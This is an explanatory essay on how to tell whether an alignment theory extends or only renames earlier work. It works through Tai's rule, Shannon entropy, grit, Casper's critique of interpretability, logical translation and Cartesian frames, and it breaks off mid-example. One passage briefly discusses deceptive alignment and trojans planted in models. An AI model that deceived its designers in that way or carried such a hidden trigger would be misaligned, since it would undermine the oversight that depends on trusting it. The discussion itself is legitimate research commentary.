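# How to tell whether an alignment theory extends an earlier theory or only renames it

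## What it means to say that a theory only renames an older one

Agent foundations is a branch of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers study idealized agents mathematically, hoping their theorems will help others understand powerful AI systems and build them safely. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes the aim as a mathematical formulation of what it means for something to be an agent. The post compares this with what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies and what the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a few simple formal models capture everything a computer could compute) did for computing, and acknowledges that the foundations do not yet exist.

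Many concepts in alignment resemble ones that economists, statisticians, logicians or control engineers already had. Critics sometimes go further and say that an alignment theory is an old theory under a new name. If they are right, a reader would do better to read the older literature, which is usually better developed. But the charge is easy to make and awkward to answer, because almost any two theories of decision-making share some vocabulary and a few formulas.

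Some of that shared vocabulary is basic. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that fixes which action it takes after each possible series of observations. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the ways the world might be, before it has observed anything. A utility function scores outcomes, and the expected utility of a policy is the average score, weighted by probability. For a policy π, possible worlds w, a prior P and a utility function U:

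EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(π, w), summed over all w.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road, which has a 0.2 chance of being closed, or a long road that is always open. The short road takes 10 minutes when open and 40 when closed, and the long road takes 18. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the policy "always take the short road" has an expected utility of −(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) = −16, which is better than −18 for the long road. If the robot can first hear an accurate traffic report, a better policy is to take the long road only when the report announces a closure, which has an expected utility of −(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 18) = −11.6.

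Economists and statisticians used all of this long before anyone worked on AI alignment, so its appearance in a newer paper doesn't show whether the paper extends an earlier theory or only renames it. Researchers are still working out how to define even the word "agent". For example, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) announced a new formal definition of agency.

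Alignment theories can resemble older work because researchers deliberately take much of their material from other fields. Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, a description of a training track, lists theoretical computer science, decision theory, philosophy of mind and computational neuroscience among the field's sources. The track starts from idealized models such as AIXI (an agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations, which no real computer could do) and then looks for where they break down. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, invites alignment researchers to use tools from theoretical economics. *Our research agenda*, a list of open problems in agent foundations, says that many existing results from other fields could be interpreted as, or extended to, results about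 agents. Whether a theory only renames an older one depends on which of these it does. Interpreting an old theorem as a statement about agents may leave its content unchanged, whereas extending it requires adding something its originators did not have.

The field's output is also open to the charge of renaming older theories. *Deconfusion* describes researchers who have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but have not yet defined them. Much of the work therefore consists of proposed definitions, which, unlike forecasts, cannot turn out false. Experiments also do little to help researchers choose between the proposals. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that he spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems. The closest he comes to an experiment is searching for papers that already contain the ideas he is developing, or discussing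 those ideas with other researchers. For someone working this way, searching for precedents is one of the few outside checks available.

### Five relations between a new theory and an old one

Renaming is one of several ways a new theory can relate to an old one, and the others are easy to mistake for it. Pythagoras's theorem, that a² + b² = c² in a right-angled triangle, gives an example of each.

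- Relabeling: presenting an earlier theory's content in new words, with nothing added that the earlier theory could not already state and deliver. Example: someone calls the longest side the "span" and announces a Span Law, that the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the span.
- Special case: what an earlier theory yields once someone fixes a quantity or adds an assumption. Example: the diagonal of a square is √2 times its side.
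- Reformulation: a new statement of the same content that makes some questions easier to ask or answer. Example: the point (a, b) lies at a distance √(a² + b²) from the origin, which lets people compute distances without drawing triangles.
- Generalization: a theory that covers cases the earlier one excluded, and gives the earlier one back when someone restores the restriction. Example: the law of cosines, c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos γ, holds for every triangle and reduces to Pythagoras's theorem when the angle γ is 90°.
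- Extension: a theory that keeps an earlier theory's content and adds theorems, constructions, solved problems or predictions that it lacked. (A construction is an explicit object, such as an algorithm or a strategy, that a theory shows how to build.) Example: a recipe for right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, which takes any whole numbers m > n and returns the sides m² − n², 2mn and m² + n²; m = 2 and n = 1 give 3, 4 and 5.

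A reformulation and a relabeling both keep the content of the original theory, but a reformulation makes some questions easier to answer. Someone who defends a theory as a reformulation should therefore give an example of such a question. Anyone can generalize a definition by dropping an assumption, but if no interesting theorem holds for the wider class, the only gain is that the definition covers more cases. A generalization is also an extension when it comes with new results.

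If a new theory is a special case of an older one, the older theory covers its subject matter, but results about the special case may still be new. Critics can therefore be wrong to say that such a theory only renames the older one. For example, Pythagoras's theorem implies that a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of length √2, but it takes a separate proof to show that √2 is not a ratio of two whole numbers.

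### Tai's rule, a plain relabeling

In a glucose tolerance test, a doctor gives the patient sugar and measures their blood sugar at intervals. The doctor may then want the total area under the resulting curve. In *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance*, Tai (1994) proposed dividing this area into small rectangles and triangles and adding up their areas. Tai published the method in *Diabetes Care* as "Tai's Model."

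With readings of 5, 8 and 6 at 0, 30 and 120 minutes, the first strip is a rectangle of 30 × 5 = 150 plus a triangle of ½ × 30 × 3 = 45, which makes 195. The second is a rectangle of 90 × 6 = 540 plus a triangle of ½ × 90 × 2 = 90, which makes 630. The total is 825. The trapezoidal rule in calculus textbooks multiplies each strip's width by the average of its two heights, which gives the same areas: 30 × 6.5 = 195 and 90 × 7 = 630. The two calculations agree for any readings, because a strip of width w with a lower side a and a higher side b has the area wa + ½w(b − a) = ½w(a + b). Babylonian astronomers were using the trapezoidal rule before 50 BCE.

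The blog post *Ground-breaking!?* (2014) lists four abilities that the paper presented as a discovery and points out that the trapezoidal rule already has all of them. For example, the paper claimed that its method allows comparisons between curves from different studies and that, unlike other formulas, it works with readings at uneven intervals. The readings above have uneven intervals, and the textbook formula handles them without alteration. Several scholars had made the same objection in letters to the journal soon after the paper appeared, including Monaco and Anderson in "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". One can translate every step of Tai's method into a step of the older rule and back again.

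### Shannon's entropy, an old formula with new theorems

A shared formula is much weaker evidence than that. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to measure how much information a source of messages produces. For a source that picks symbol i with probability pᵢ, he settled on

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and called it the entropy of the source. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Physicists already had this expression. It belongs to statistical mechanics, the theory that explains how gases and other large systems behave from the motions of their particles. Gibbs's entropy is the same sum multiplied by a constant, with pᵢ as the probability that the system is in state i, and a closely related quantity appears in Boltzmann's work.

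In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon told readers they would recognize the form of his formula for uncertainty from statistical mechanics, named Boltzmann, and cited a 1938 physics textbook. He also proved that, up to a choice of unit, no other formula meets three reasonable conditions on a measure of uncertainty. But he called this proof unnecessary to the theory and wrote, "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications."

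The main implications were theorems about coding, including one for channels without noise. If a source produces H bits per symbol and the channel carries C bits per second, some code transmits at a rate arbitrarily close to C/H symbols per second, and no code exceeds that rate. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. A code that uses two binary digits for every letter is longer than necessary. Using 0, 10, 110 and 111 instead gives the more common letters shorter code words and averages exactly 1.75 digits per letter, so 1,000 letters take about 1,750 digits instead of 2,000. The theorem implies that no code has a lower average.

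The theorem for noisy channels was more surprising. Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired without the rate of transmission falling to zero, as it would if the sender relied on repeating the message more and more times. He defined the capacity of a noisy channel as the largest possible difference between the entropy of the input and the uncertainty about the input that remains once the receiver has seen the output. Some code can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, but no code can do so above it. In his example, a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. It transmits information at 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the wrong digits, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong.

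Nothing in statistical mechanics corresponds to these results. The lecture notes *Boltzmann Entropy, Gibbs Entropy, Shannon Information* frame Boltzmann's problem as why a gas prefers its equilibrium state, which involves no encoder, receiver or rate of error. Part of Shannon's mathematics does carry over into physics. He showed that, for most purposes, one can treat a source's long messages of N symbols as if there were only about 2^(HN) of them, all equally likely. This count has the same form as Boltzmann's count of the ways to arrange N particles, but physicists had not taken the step from such a count to a limit on codes. Physics later borrowed from Shannon too. The encyclopedia article *Information Theory* recounts how Edwin T. Jaynes derived the probability distributions of statistical mechanics by maximizing Shannon's entropy.

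Shannon proved the noisy-channel theorem by averaging over randomly chosen codes to show that a good one must exist. He admitted that, apart from some trivial and limiting cases, nobody had an explicit description of codes that approach the ideal. The theorem was new even though the construction was missing, which is a reason to check for theorems and constructions separately.

Shannon's paper also contains a generalization and a reformulation. In 1928 Hartley had argued for measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, assuming all were equally likely. Shannon's H also covers unequal probabilities, and reduces to Hartley's log n when each of n messages has probability 1/n. A later theorem restates the noisy-channel result as a count of the signals that a receiver can reliably tell apart, which shows the link with the noiseless case. Whether "Shannon's theory"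 was new therefore depends on which part is meant, since the coding theorems were new but the formula was not.

### Credit, content and usefulness

The charge of renaming runs together three questions: who deserves the credit, whether the content is new, and whether the work is useful.

Tai replied to her critics that she had worked out the method independently in 1981, during a session with her statistical adviser, and that her colleagues had been using it and wanted something to cite. She called the concept behind it "obviously common sense". If her account is right, she didn't copy the rule, but it still predates her work. Credit can also belong partly to a predecessor when the content is new. Shannon's coding theorems were new, although Weaver, in his part of *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), traced Shannon's work back to Boltzmann's remark of 1894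 that entropy is related to "missing information", and credited von Neumann with pointing out the connection.

Usefulness is also separate from novelty. *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research* (Allison, Paultre and colleagues, 1995) noted signs in recent articles that many investigators were unclear about how to use such areas. Those investigators may well have benefited from a plain statement of an ancient rule, and Tai's paper had more than 500 citations by March 2025. New content can also be useless. A commenter under Altair's post argues that most pure mathematics never finds a practical application, and gives the example of an algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem) but has constants so large that nobody could use it. Another commenter replies that information theory and Turing machines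 also came out of philosophical and mathematical thinking. Their disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to fund agent foundations, but it doesn't affect whether a particular theorem is new.

### The steps of the procedure

To judge whether a theory only renames an older one, a reviewer compares their content alone. The reviewer first states exactly what is claimed as new, then finds the closest earlier theory, in the strongest form published by the relevant date. Next, the reviewer translates the definitions and claims of each theory into the terms of the other and notes what the translation loses. The reviewer then checks separately for theorems, constructions, solved problems and predictions that the earlier theory lacked. The verdict is given on a scale, since a theory can be old in one part and new in another.

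## Stating what is claimed as new and finding the closest earlier theory

Disputes about novelty often start from a sentence too vague to test, such as "this paper introduces a new framework for agency". The reviewer first finds the passages that describe the contribution, decides what kind of thing is claimed as new, and replaces the vague sentence with claims that could turn out false, each written out with its assumptions. Critics have to be just as specific. Someone who objects that a theory "is just control theory" should name a published result in control theory and the claim whose novelty it is meant to disprove.

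A paper can claim six kinds of novelty, and each needs a different rival.

| Claimed as new | Rival to look for |
|---|---|
| Definition | An older definition that picks out the same objects |
| Theorem | An older theorem that reaches the same or a stronger conclusion from the same or weaker assumptions |
| Algorithm | An older procedure that gives the same outputs at no greater cost |
| Problem | An older statement of the same question, solved or not |
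| Explanation | An older account that derives the same fact from the same causes |
| Application | An earlier use of the same tool on the same kind of case |

The candidates for the closest earlier theory may come from different fields, as Gibbs's entropy and Hartley's measure do for Shannon's paper. In psychology, *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* describes a view that separates a theory's formal structure from the cases its users intend to apply it to. Shannon's theory shares a formal structure with Gibbs's but is meant for different cases.

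### Searching under other names

Authors tend to search the literature in their own vocabulary, which is the one least likely to turn up a duplicate. *What are we really measuring* lists reasons why psychologists keep using several names for one thing: different research traditions prefer different terms, and subfields do not communicate. A reviewer therefore needs to search by features that survive a change of vocabulary:

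- The mathematical object. Remove the names and write down what remains, for example "a function from histories to probabilities over actions".
- The problem solved. Ask who else would have needed an answer, and what they would have called it.
- The assumptions. List what the theory takes for granted about the actors, their information and their goals, and look for fields that start from the same list.

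Tai's method is an example. Its object is the area under straight lines that join a series of points. The problem it addresses is how to get a total from readings taken at intervals, as when estimating a distance from occasional readings of a car's speed. It assumes that the quantity changes steadily between readings. Searching for the object, the problem or the assumption would lead to a textbook on numerical integration, even if the textbook never mentioned glucose.

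Searching by assumptions is the most useful of the three when two fields model similar situations for different purposes. For example, searching for "several actors, one shared payoff, different information" leads to the economic theory of teams, an easily overlooked rival to alignment models of a machine assisting a human. It also helps to work out the smallest interesting example and show it to specialists in the other field, who may recognize the calculation even if they have never heard the new theory's name for it. Failing to find a rival is only weak evidence that none exists.

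Searching by problem produces the most false matches, because two theories can address the same question and answer it differently. In a comment on *EIS V* (Casper, 2023), a blog post discussed below, a reader compared finite factored sets with academic work on causal representation learning. Both concern how to study causes and effects when nobody has specified the variables in advance. Another reader asked where the academic work already contained finite factored sets. The commenter replied that he meant they were distinct approaches to the same question, and that he doubted researchers unfamiliar with the existing literature would improve on it. His doubt is a reason to read the literature, but it does not show that finite factored sets only rename earlier work.

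### Choosing a rival and fixing its date

When a search turns up several candidates, the closest earlier theory is the one that leaves the least for the new theory to add. It need not be the most famous candidate or the one the authors chose for comparison. If two candidates cover different parts of the claim, the reviewer should test the new theory against both. The reviewer may treat them as a single earlier theory only if someone had already combined them or if combining them would have been routine at the time. Otherwise, the combination may be the new contribution.

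An earlier theory can also be too general to be a useful comparison. Anyone can describe a chess program as a Turing machine, but Turing's 1936 paper does not contain a good chess program. The earlier theory has to yield the claimed result, not just provide the terms to express it.

The reviewer must also fix the earlier theory at a date, normally the day the new claim first became public. The theory then includes everything published by that date and whatever followed from it by routine steps. Without this rule, defenders of the older theory can add the new result to it and claim it was there all along. Someone could have said in 1949, for instance, that Hartley's measure also handles unequal probabilities if one averages log(1/p) over the messages, but that average is Shannon's H. If defenders could extend a theory this way, they could call every new theory a relabeling, and the charge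 would not separate real extensions from renamings.

The new theory needs a date too, since its authors may revise it in response to critics. Later versions of both theories matter to someone choosing which to use today, but they don't show what was new at the time.

### What psychologists learned from duplicate concepts

Psychologists have long faced this problem because they study traits, such as intelligence and self-control, that they can only measure indirectly. A psychologist may propose a trait (a "construct") and write a questionnaire for it without noticing that a colleague's questionnaire measures the same thing.

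The jingle fallacy is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives the example of two measures labeled "orderliness", one with the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything". The first may measure spontaneity. The jangle fallacy is to assume that two things differ because their names do. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* reports that the jingle fallacy was defined more than 120 years ago and that the original example of the jangle fallacy was "intelligence" and "achievement".

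A critic who says a theory only relabels an earlier one is accusing it of jangle, but the critic can commit the jingle fallacy, for example by treating two theories as one because both use the word "entropy". *Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists have paid more attention to jangle than to jingle, partly because standard statistical tools detect redundancy fairly easily, and that they therefore risk mistaking real differences for needless duplication.

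Two of the standard tests of a measure have counterparts for theories. Discriminant validity requires that a measure not correlate too strongly with measures of supposedly different things. Incremental validity requires that it improve predictions made with existing measures.

A measure can predict an outcome without having any incremental validity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an established trait has a correlation of 0.25 with students' grades, a new trait has one of 0.2, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the trait accounts for: 6.25% for the old trait and 4% for the new one. The share for both together is

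(0.25² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.0225 / 0.36 = 6.25%.

The new trait adds nothing. If the correlation between the traits were 0.3 instead, the two together would account for about 8%. How much a new measure adds therefore depends on which older measure it is compared with.

The best-known recent dispute of this kind is about grit. Duckworth and colleagues (2007) defined it in *Grit* as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. They tested whether it predicted outcomes that included the grades of 138 Ivy League undergraduates, retention in two West Point classes of more than 1,200 cadets each, and the rankings of 175 children in the National Spelling Bee. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the variation in success. It was highly correlated with conscientiousness, the established trait of being organized, productive and responsible, but they reported that it predicted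 success beyond what IQ and conscientiousness could. They explained that grit differs from conscientiousness in specifying "consistent goals and interests" (quoted in Zissman and Ganzach, 2020).

Credé, Tynan and Harms tested these claims in *Much ado about grit* (2017), a meta-analysis that pooled 584 effect sizes from 88 independent samples with 66,807 people. They found that grit was very strongly correlated with conscientiousness and only moderately correlated with performance. Its correlation with high school grades was 0.17, so grit accounted for about 3% of the variation in grades. The data also did not confirm that grit's two components, perseverance of effort and consistency of interest, belong to a single higher-order trait.

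Of grit's two components, perseverance predicted outcomes significantly better than consistency of interests, and it explained some variation in academic performance even after the researchers controlled for conscientiousness. Grit's defenders had used consistency of interests to distinguish grit from conscientiousness, but it was the weaker predictor. Grit as a whole looks mostly like jangle, but judging it only as a whole would have hidden what perseverance adds.

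The choice of comparison also mattered here, because a new measure can easily outperform a poorly chosen older one. Nautilus' *The Weak Case for Grit* points out that many of Duckworth's examples of grit outperforming older measures came from studies that did not compare it with conscientiousness, its most obvious competitor.

Besides correlations with outcomes, psychologists compare how two constructs relate to a range of other variables. *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) recommends stating hypotheses about where these correlations should differ. Similarly, before comparing their theory with its rival, defenders of an alignment theory could name a question whose answer should differ between the two.

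### The charge against mechanistic interpretability

Stephen Casper made the most detailed charge of this kind inside AI safety. When the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, he was a PhD student at MIT working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. His twelve-post Engineer's Interpretability Sequence criticizes mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a network's behavior by identifying the mechanisms that produce it. In the fifth post, *EIS V*, he accuses interpretability researchers in AI safety of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms". These three accusations are different, and his examples support some better than others.

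The broadest example concerns the problem of explaining a network, which a researcher does by guessing what program it has learned and then testing the guess. Casper argues that the guessing is a form of program synthesis or induction (finding a program that fits a task or a set of inputs and outputs) or, if the researcher works from the network's structure, of translation between programming languages. These fields have textbooks on why such work is hard to scale. Casper concludes that studying small networks by hand will not get researchers far and that they should automate the guessing, starting from existing methods that turn networks into decision trees or short programs.

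One commenter thought it reasonable to tell researchers to read this literature, but "far too strong" to call their work reinventing or renaming. Another said they had already written about a similar analogy with reverse engineering compiled software. Casper replied that those posts drew analogies without providing methods. A third said that almost any explanatory model, including equations for the movement of the stars, could count as the solution to a program synthesis problem. This last objection shows that program synthesis is too general a rival. Casper's comparison gives a good reason to expect difficulty, but it does not show that program synthesis already contained the explanations that interpretability researchers found.

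Casper's comparison of causal scrubbing with network compression is narrower. He finds causal scrubbing exciting as a way to test hypotheses about what the parts of a network do. He criticizes using related techniques to generate hypotheses by finding parts of a network that can be removed without harming its performance. He calls this a form of compression and warns that the remaining part may not reveal a meaningful mechanism. As evidence, he cites a 2020 result by Ramanujan and colleagues, who made randomly initialized networks perform a task just by deleting connections.

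A commenter suggested that the work of Geiger, Icard and Potts on causal abstraction was a closer precedent for the testing itself. That work asks whether the causal effects of a simple model's parts summarize the causal effects of a network's parts. One of the developers of causal scrubbing replied that they had known this work well and thought it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. Omitting the citation failed to give credit, but only a comparison of the two methods could show whether the content of causal scrubbing was new.

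Casper's longest example is about definitions. Researchers in AI safety call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and use "superposition" for the way a network packs many features into the same neurons. Casper argues that much of this work is not very novel given the literature on entanglement, a term that Bengio and colleagues used in 2012 for representations mixed together among neurons. He also lists a 1989 paper by Thorpe on representing more concepts than there are dimensions, and a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues that used "polysemous" and "superposition" for the meanings of words. All of these predate the 2017 and 2020 articles by Olah and colleagues that he criticizes. He also cites a 2019 paper on "semantic bottlenecking", which can count as an earlier rival only to the 2020 article.

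A small example shows why the choice among these rivals matters. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts, one by the activations (1, 1) and the other by (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both concepts, but adding and subtracting the activations separates them. Now suppose the two neurons represent three concepts, by vectors of equal length 120° apart. No linear change of coordinates can give each concept its own axis, because there are only two axes. One can still tell which concepts are present if one or two are active, but if all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and both activations are zero.

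"Entanglement" in the broad sense covers both situations, but the question of how many concepts fit, and how rarely they must occur together, arises only in the second. For claims about that question, Thorpe's paper is a closer match than the general literature on entanglement. The reviewer would then have to check whether Thorpe or Arora and colleagues already had the results that later researchers presented as new. A commenter asked Casper nearly the same question, whether an older paper on entanglement had made the same points with similar experiments. Casper answered that the newer work had started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant effort, but he didn't name such a paper.

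In 2022 Elhage and colleagues introduced an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, so that each would respond to fewer concepts. Casper notes that competition between neurons was already a known remedy for entanglement, and that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, used a form of it. This weakens any claim that the general idea was new, though the particular function could still be new.

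Casper says that detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its designers' goals, is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and a trigger sets off. A commenter objected that deception depends on how a system reasons and does not reliably produce wildly different behavior. In the summary at the end of his sequence, Casper more cautiously describes the two tasks as very similar but not entirely equivalent. He also argues that "contrast-consistent search", a method for predicting from a model's activations when it will say something dishonest, would be better called contrastive probing. He presents this as a nitpick about a name and a gap in the citations, and thinks the approach is promising.

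Some readers defended renaming. One argued that people do not see every consequence of what they know, so a new framing can work as a shortcut. Casper, posting as scasper, accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that this justified redundant work done in isolation. Another commenter thought it normal for two groups to study the same topic under different names, and said that a convincing charge of renaming would identify a result claimed as new and the earlier paper that contains it. By that standard, Casper's examples make a good case that researchers neglected relevant literature, but they do not establish that the whole field is a relabeling of earlier work.

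The two groups have since moved closer together. Casper worked with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a 2025 survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The groups' vocabularies have also begun to mix. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), Mueller, Lee and colleagues described a goal of interpretability as recovering disentangled representations of concepts. They proposed testing sparse autoencoders, a common tool for separating features in superposition, on several concepts at once, such as sentiment and tense, because testing one feature at a time may assume an independence that does not hold in practice. "Mechanistic interpretability" has itself become a case of jingle. Some people use it for a technical approach and others for a community of researchers, so work from outside that community may not get the label even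 if it fits the technical definition.

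## Translating between the two theories, tested on Cartesian frames

Once a reviewer has a precise claim and its closest earlier rival, they can test how much of each theory the other can express. They do this by writing a translation, a rule that turns each definition and claim of one theory into a definition or claim of the other. The rule has to cover every sentence, so a list of resemblances is not enough.

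The reviewer uses the older theory's vocabulary to define each term that the new theory leaves undefined. Words such as "and", "not" and "every" stay the same. These definitions determine how every longer sentence is translated. The reviewer checks that each axiom of the new theory translates into a theorem of the older one, then does the same in the opposite direction. Finally, they translate some sentences there and back to check whether they keep their original meaning.

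For example, one theory of order starts from ≤ and another starts from <. The first can define x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y", and the second can define x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y". Translating x ≤ y into the second theory and back gives "(x ≤ y and x ≠ y) or x = y", which is equivalent to x ≤ y.

### Definitional and conservative extensions

Adding the symbol < to the theory of ≤, together with the definition above, gives a definitional extension, which is the old theory plus new symbols that are each explicitly defined in the old vocabulary. As Weatherall explains in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), a definitional extension can express exactly what the original theory can, but has more words for doing so. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each has a definitional extension and the two extensions prove exactly the same sentences. The theories of ≤ and < are equivalent in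 this sense.

A conservative extension meets a weaker condition. It may add any symbols and axioms, provided that it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. For example, suppose a theory's only axiom is that there are exactly two coins, and we add the word "marked" and the axiom that exactly one coin is marked. The extended theory proves nothing new about the number of coins, so the extension is conservative. But it isn't definitional, because the old vocabulary can only express whether two coins are the same or different, and so cannot single out either as the marked one.

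A critic may therefore be right that a new theory proves nothing new in the older theory's terms but wrong to call it a relabeling, because the new theory may include claims that can't be stated in those terms.

In logic, one theory interprets another if some translation turns every theorem of the second into a theorem of the first. Two theories are mutually interpretable if each interprets the other. They are bi-interpretable if the two translations also undo each other, so that each theory can define a match between its original objects and the ones obtained by translating there and back.

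The two coin theories are mutually interpretable but not bi-interpretable. The theory with a marked coin interprets the theory without one if the mark is ignored. The reverse translation uses ordered pairs of unmarked coins. Pairs that repeat a coin count as the marked coin, and pairs of different coins count as the other, so both axioms of the larger theory hold. But translating the unmarked theory into the marked one and back replaces the two coins with the two kinds of pair. No formula can match each coin to a kind, because swapping the coins leaves both kinds unchanged. A critic who has translated in both directions therefore still has to check that the two translations fit together.

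### Removing a construct locally

Some translations preserve every answer only by rewriting everything. Programming languages are a good place to study this because nearly all of them can compute the same functions, so what they can compute does not distinguish them. In *On the expressive power of programming languages*, Felleisen (1991) compared them another way, by adapting the logicians' idea of a definitional extension. His test is whether a programmer can remove a new construct locally, using a fixed template, or has to reorganize the whole program.

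The construct "repeat s until e" runs the instruction s, checks whether e is true, and starts again if it is not. In a language without it, a programmer can write "s; while not e do s" instead. This replacement works for any s and e and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so "repeat" adds no expressive power.

Felleisen's contrasting example is a procedure that handles transactions and counts them. In a language with assignment (an instruction that changes the value of a variable), the procedure can keep a private counter and add one at each call. Without assignment, it must take the current count as an extra input and return the new count along with its result. Every part of the program that calls the procedure must then handle the count too.

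Felleisen also proved a theorem that can show that no template exists. If two phrases are interchangeable in every program of the old language, but adding a construct makes it possible to tell them apart, then no template in the old language can express that construct. For instance, in a language without assignment, calling a procedure twice and discarding the first result is equivalent to calling it once. Adding assignment breaks this equivalence, because a procedure can then alter itself during the first call so that the second never finishes. The converse of the theorem is false, since Felleisen gives a construct that preserves all the old equivalences but that the old language still cannot express.

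The test would be trivial if translations could change the whole program. As Felleisen notes, one could then encode a program as a whole number and write an interpreter to run it, so any language able to compute everything computable could "express" any feature. Describing a chess program as a Turing machine shows little for the same reason.

### The cost of a translation

Even a local translation can be impractical. One of Felleisen's examples is "let", which gives a name to an expression. In a language with strict rules about types of data, his translation removes "let" by copying the expression wherever the name occurs. This is harmless for a single name. But if a program introduces 30 names in a row and defines each one after the first by using the previous name twice, the last name expands into 2²⁹ copies of the first expression, or about 537 million. The program still gives the same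 result, but a page of code has become too long for anyone to read.

If a translation turns a problem of size n into one of size 2ⁿ, even a method that only reads its input once will take exponential time. The answers are preserved, but finding them this way becomes impractical as n grows. One translation of assistance games, discussed later, has this defect. The reviewer should compare the size of a typical problem before and after translation, and then the best methods available for each version. A more efficient translation may exist, so a defender who relies on the inefficiency of this one should give a reason to think that it is unavoidable.

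How much this matters depends on what is claimed for the new theory. A translation is lossless if it can be reversed and preserves the questions, answers and computing requirements that matter to that claim. An exponential translation may be enough to show that a definition is old, but not that a fast algorithm is old.

### What philosophers of science mean by equivalent theories

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about physics. In the first two thirds of the twentieth century, some held that theories are equivalent if they make the same predictions. In the 1970s Clark Glymour argued for a stricter standard, that each theory's assertions should be translatable into the other's while preserving truth. He used definitional equivalence to make this precise. Physicists rarely state their theories in formal logic, so for real cases Glymour required only that each model of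 one theory (a mathematical structure that fits the theory) convert into a unique model of the other, and vice versa.

Glymour's best-known example compares two versions of Newtonian gravity. In the usual version, a gravitational field makes bodies accelerate. In the other, there is no field, and bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime. Both versions give the same distribution of mass and the same motions. But several models of the usual version correspond to a single model of the curved one, so the conversion back is not unique. Glymour concluded from this that the theories are not equivalent.

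Weatherall objected that, by the same argument, two formulations of electromagnetism that physicists use interchangeably would be different theories. One describes electromagnetic fields directly, and the other uses quantities called potentials. Many different potentials give the same field, and physicists regard them as descriptions of one situation. Hans Halvorson had already argued that a theory is more than a collection of models, because the relationships among the models matter too. Both philosophers proposed representing a theory as a category, which consists of objects (here, models) and arrows between them. Two theories are categorically equivalent if a translation matches up their models, treating isomorphic models as the same, and preserves all the arrows. For physical theories, the translation must also preserve predictions. If the category includes arrows between potentials that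 give the same field, the two formulations of electromagnetism are equivalent. Otherwise they are not. The answer for gravity depends on a similar choice.

The proposals differ in strictness. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks logical equivalence as the strongest of the standard criteria, followed by definitional equivalence, then Morita equivalence, a generalization that can compare theories with different sorts of objects, and then categorical equivalence. Laurenz Hudetz thought categorical equivalence too permissive, because one could take a category of structureless points and choose its arrows so that it came out equivalent to a physical theory. In *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), Weatherall himself expressed doubt that a category's structure is enough to capture the structure of a theory. Sarita Rosenstock defends a more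 modest use of the method, to examine a proposed relationship between two theories and find out what the translation leaves out.

Others hold that no formal criterion can be sufficient. Lawrence Sklar replied to Glymour that physical theories come with interpretations. For example, the mathematics of Brownian motion applies both to a grain of pollen in a fluid and to prices on a stock market. Exchanging "position" and "price" translates one theory into the other, but the two describe different things. Kevin Coffey argues that equivalence is itself a question about interpretation. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) points out that all the formal criteria set aside intended meanings, so for some pairs of theories even logical equivalence is too weak a requirement.

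The formal criteria are the right tools for judging a charge of renaming if the disputed claim is mathematical. If the claim is that the theory has a new application, Sklar's objection applies, and a perfect match between the formulas does not settle whether anyone had used them for that purpose before.

### Cartesian frames, with an umbrella

Cartesian frames make a good test case because their inventor supplied the translation himself. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledged that they are "exactly Chu spaces", mathematical objects that Po-Hsiang Chu constructed in 1979 as a student of Michael Barr. Garrabrant gave them a new name because he interprets them as models of agency, which draws attention to different mathematical questions.

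A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that takes an a in A and an e in E and returns a world a · e. If A and E are finite, one can write the frame as a matrix. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides, uses the example of an agent who may carry an umbrella and weather that may be rainy or sunny.

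| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

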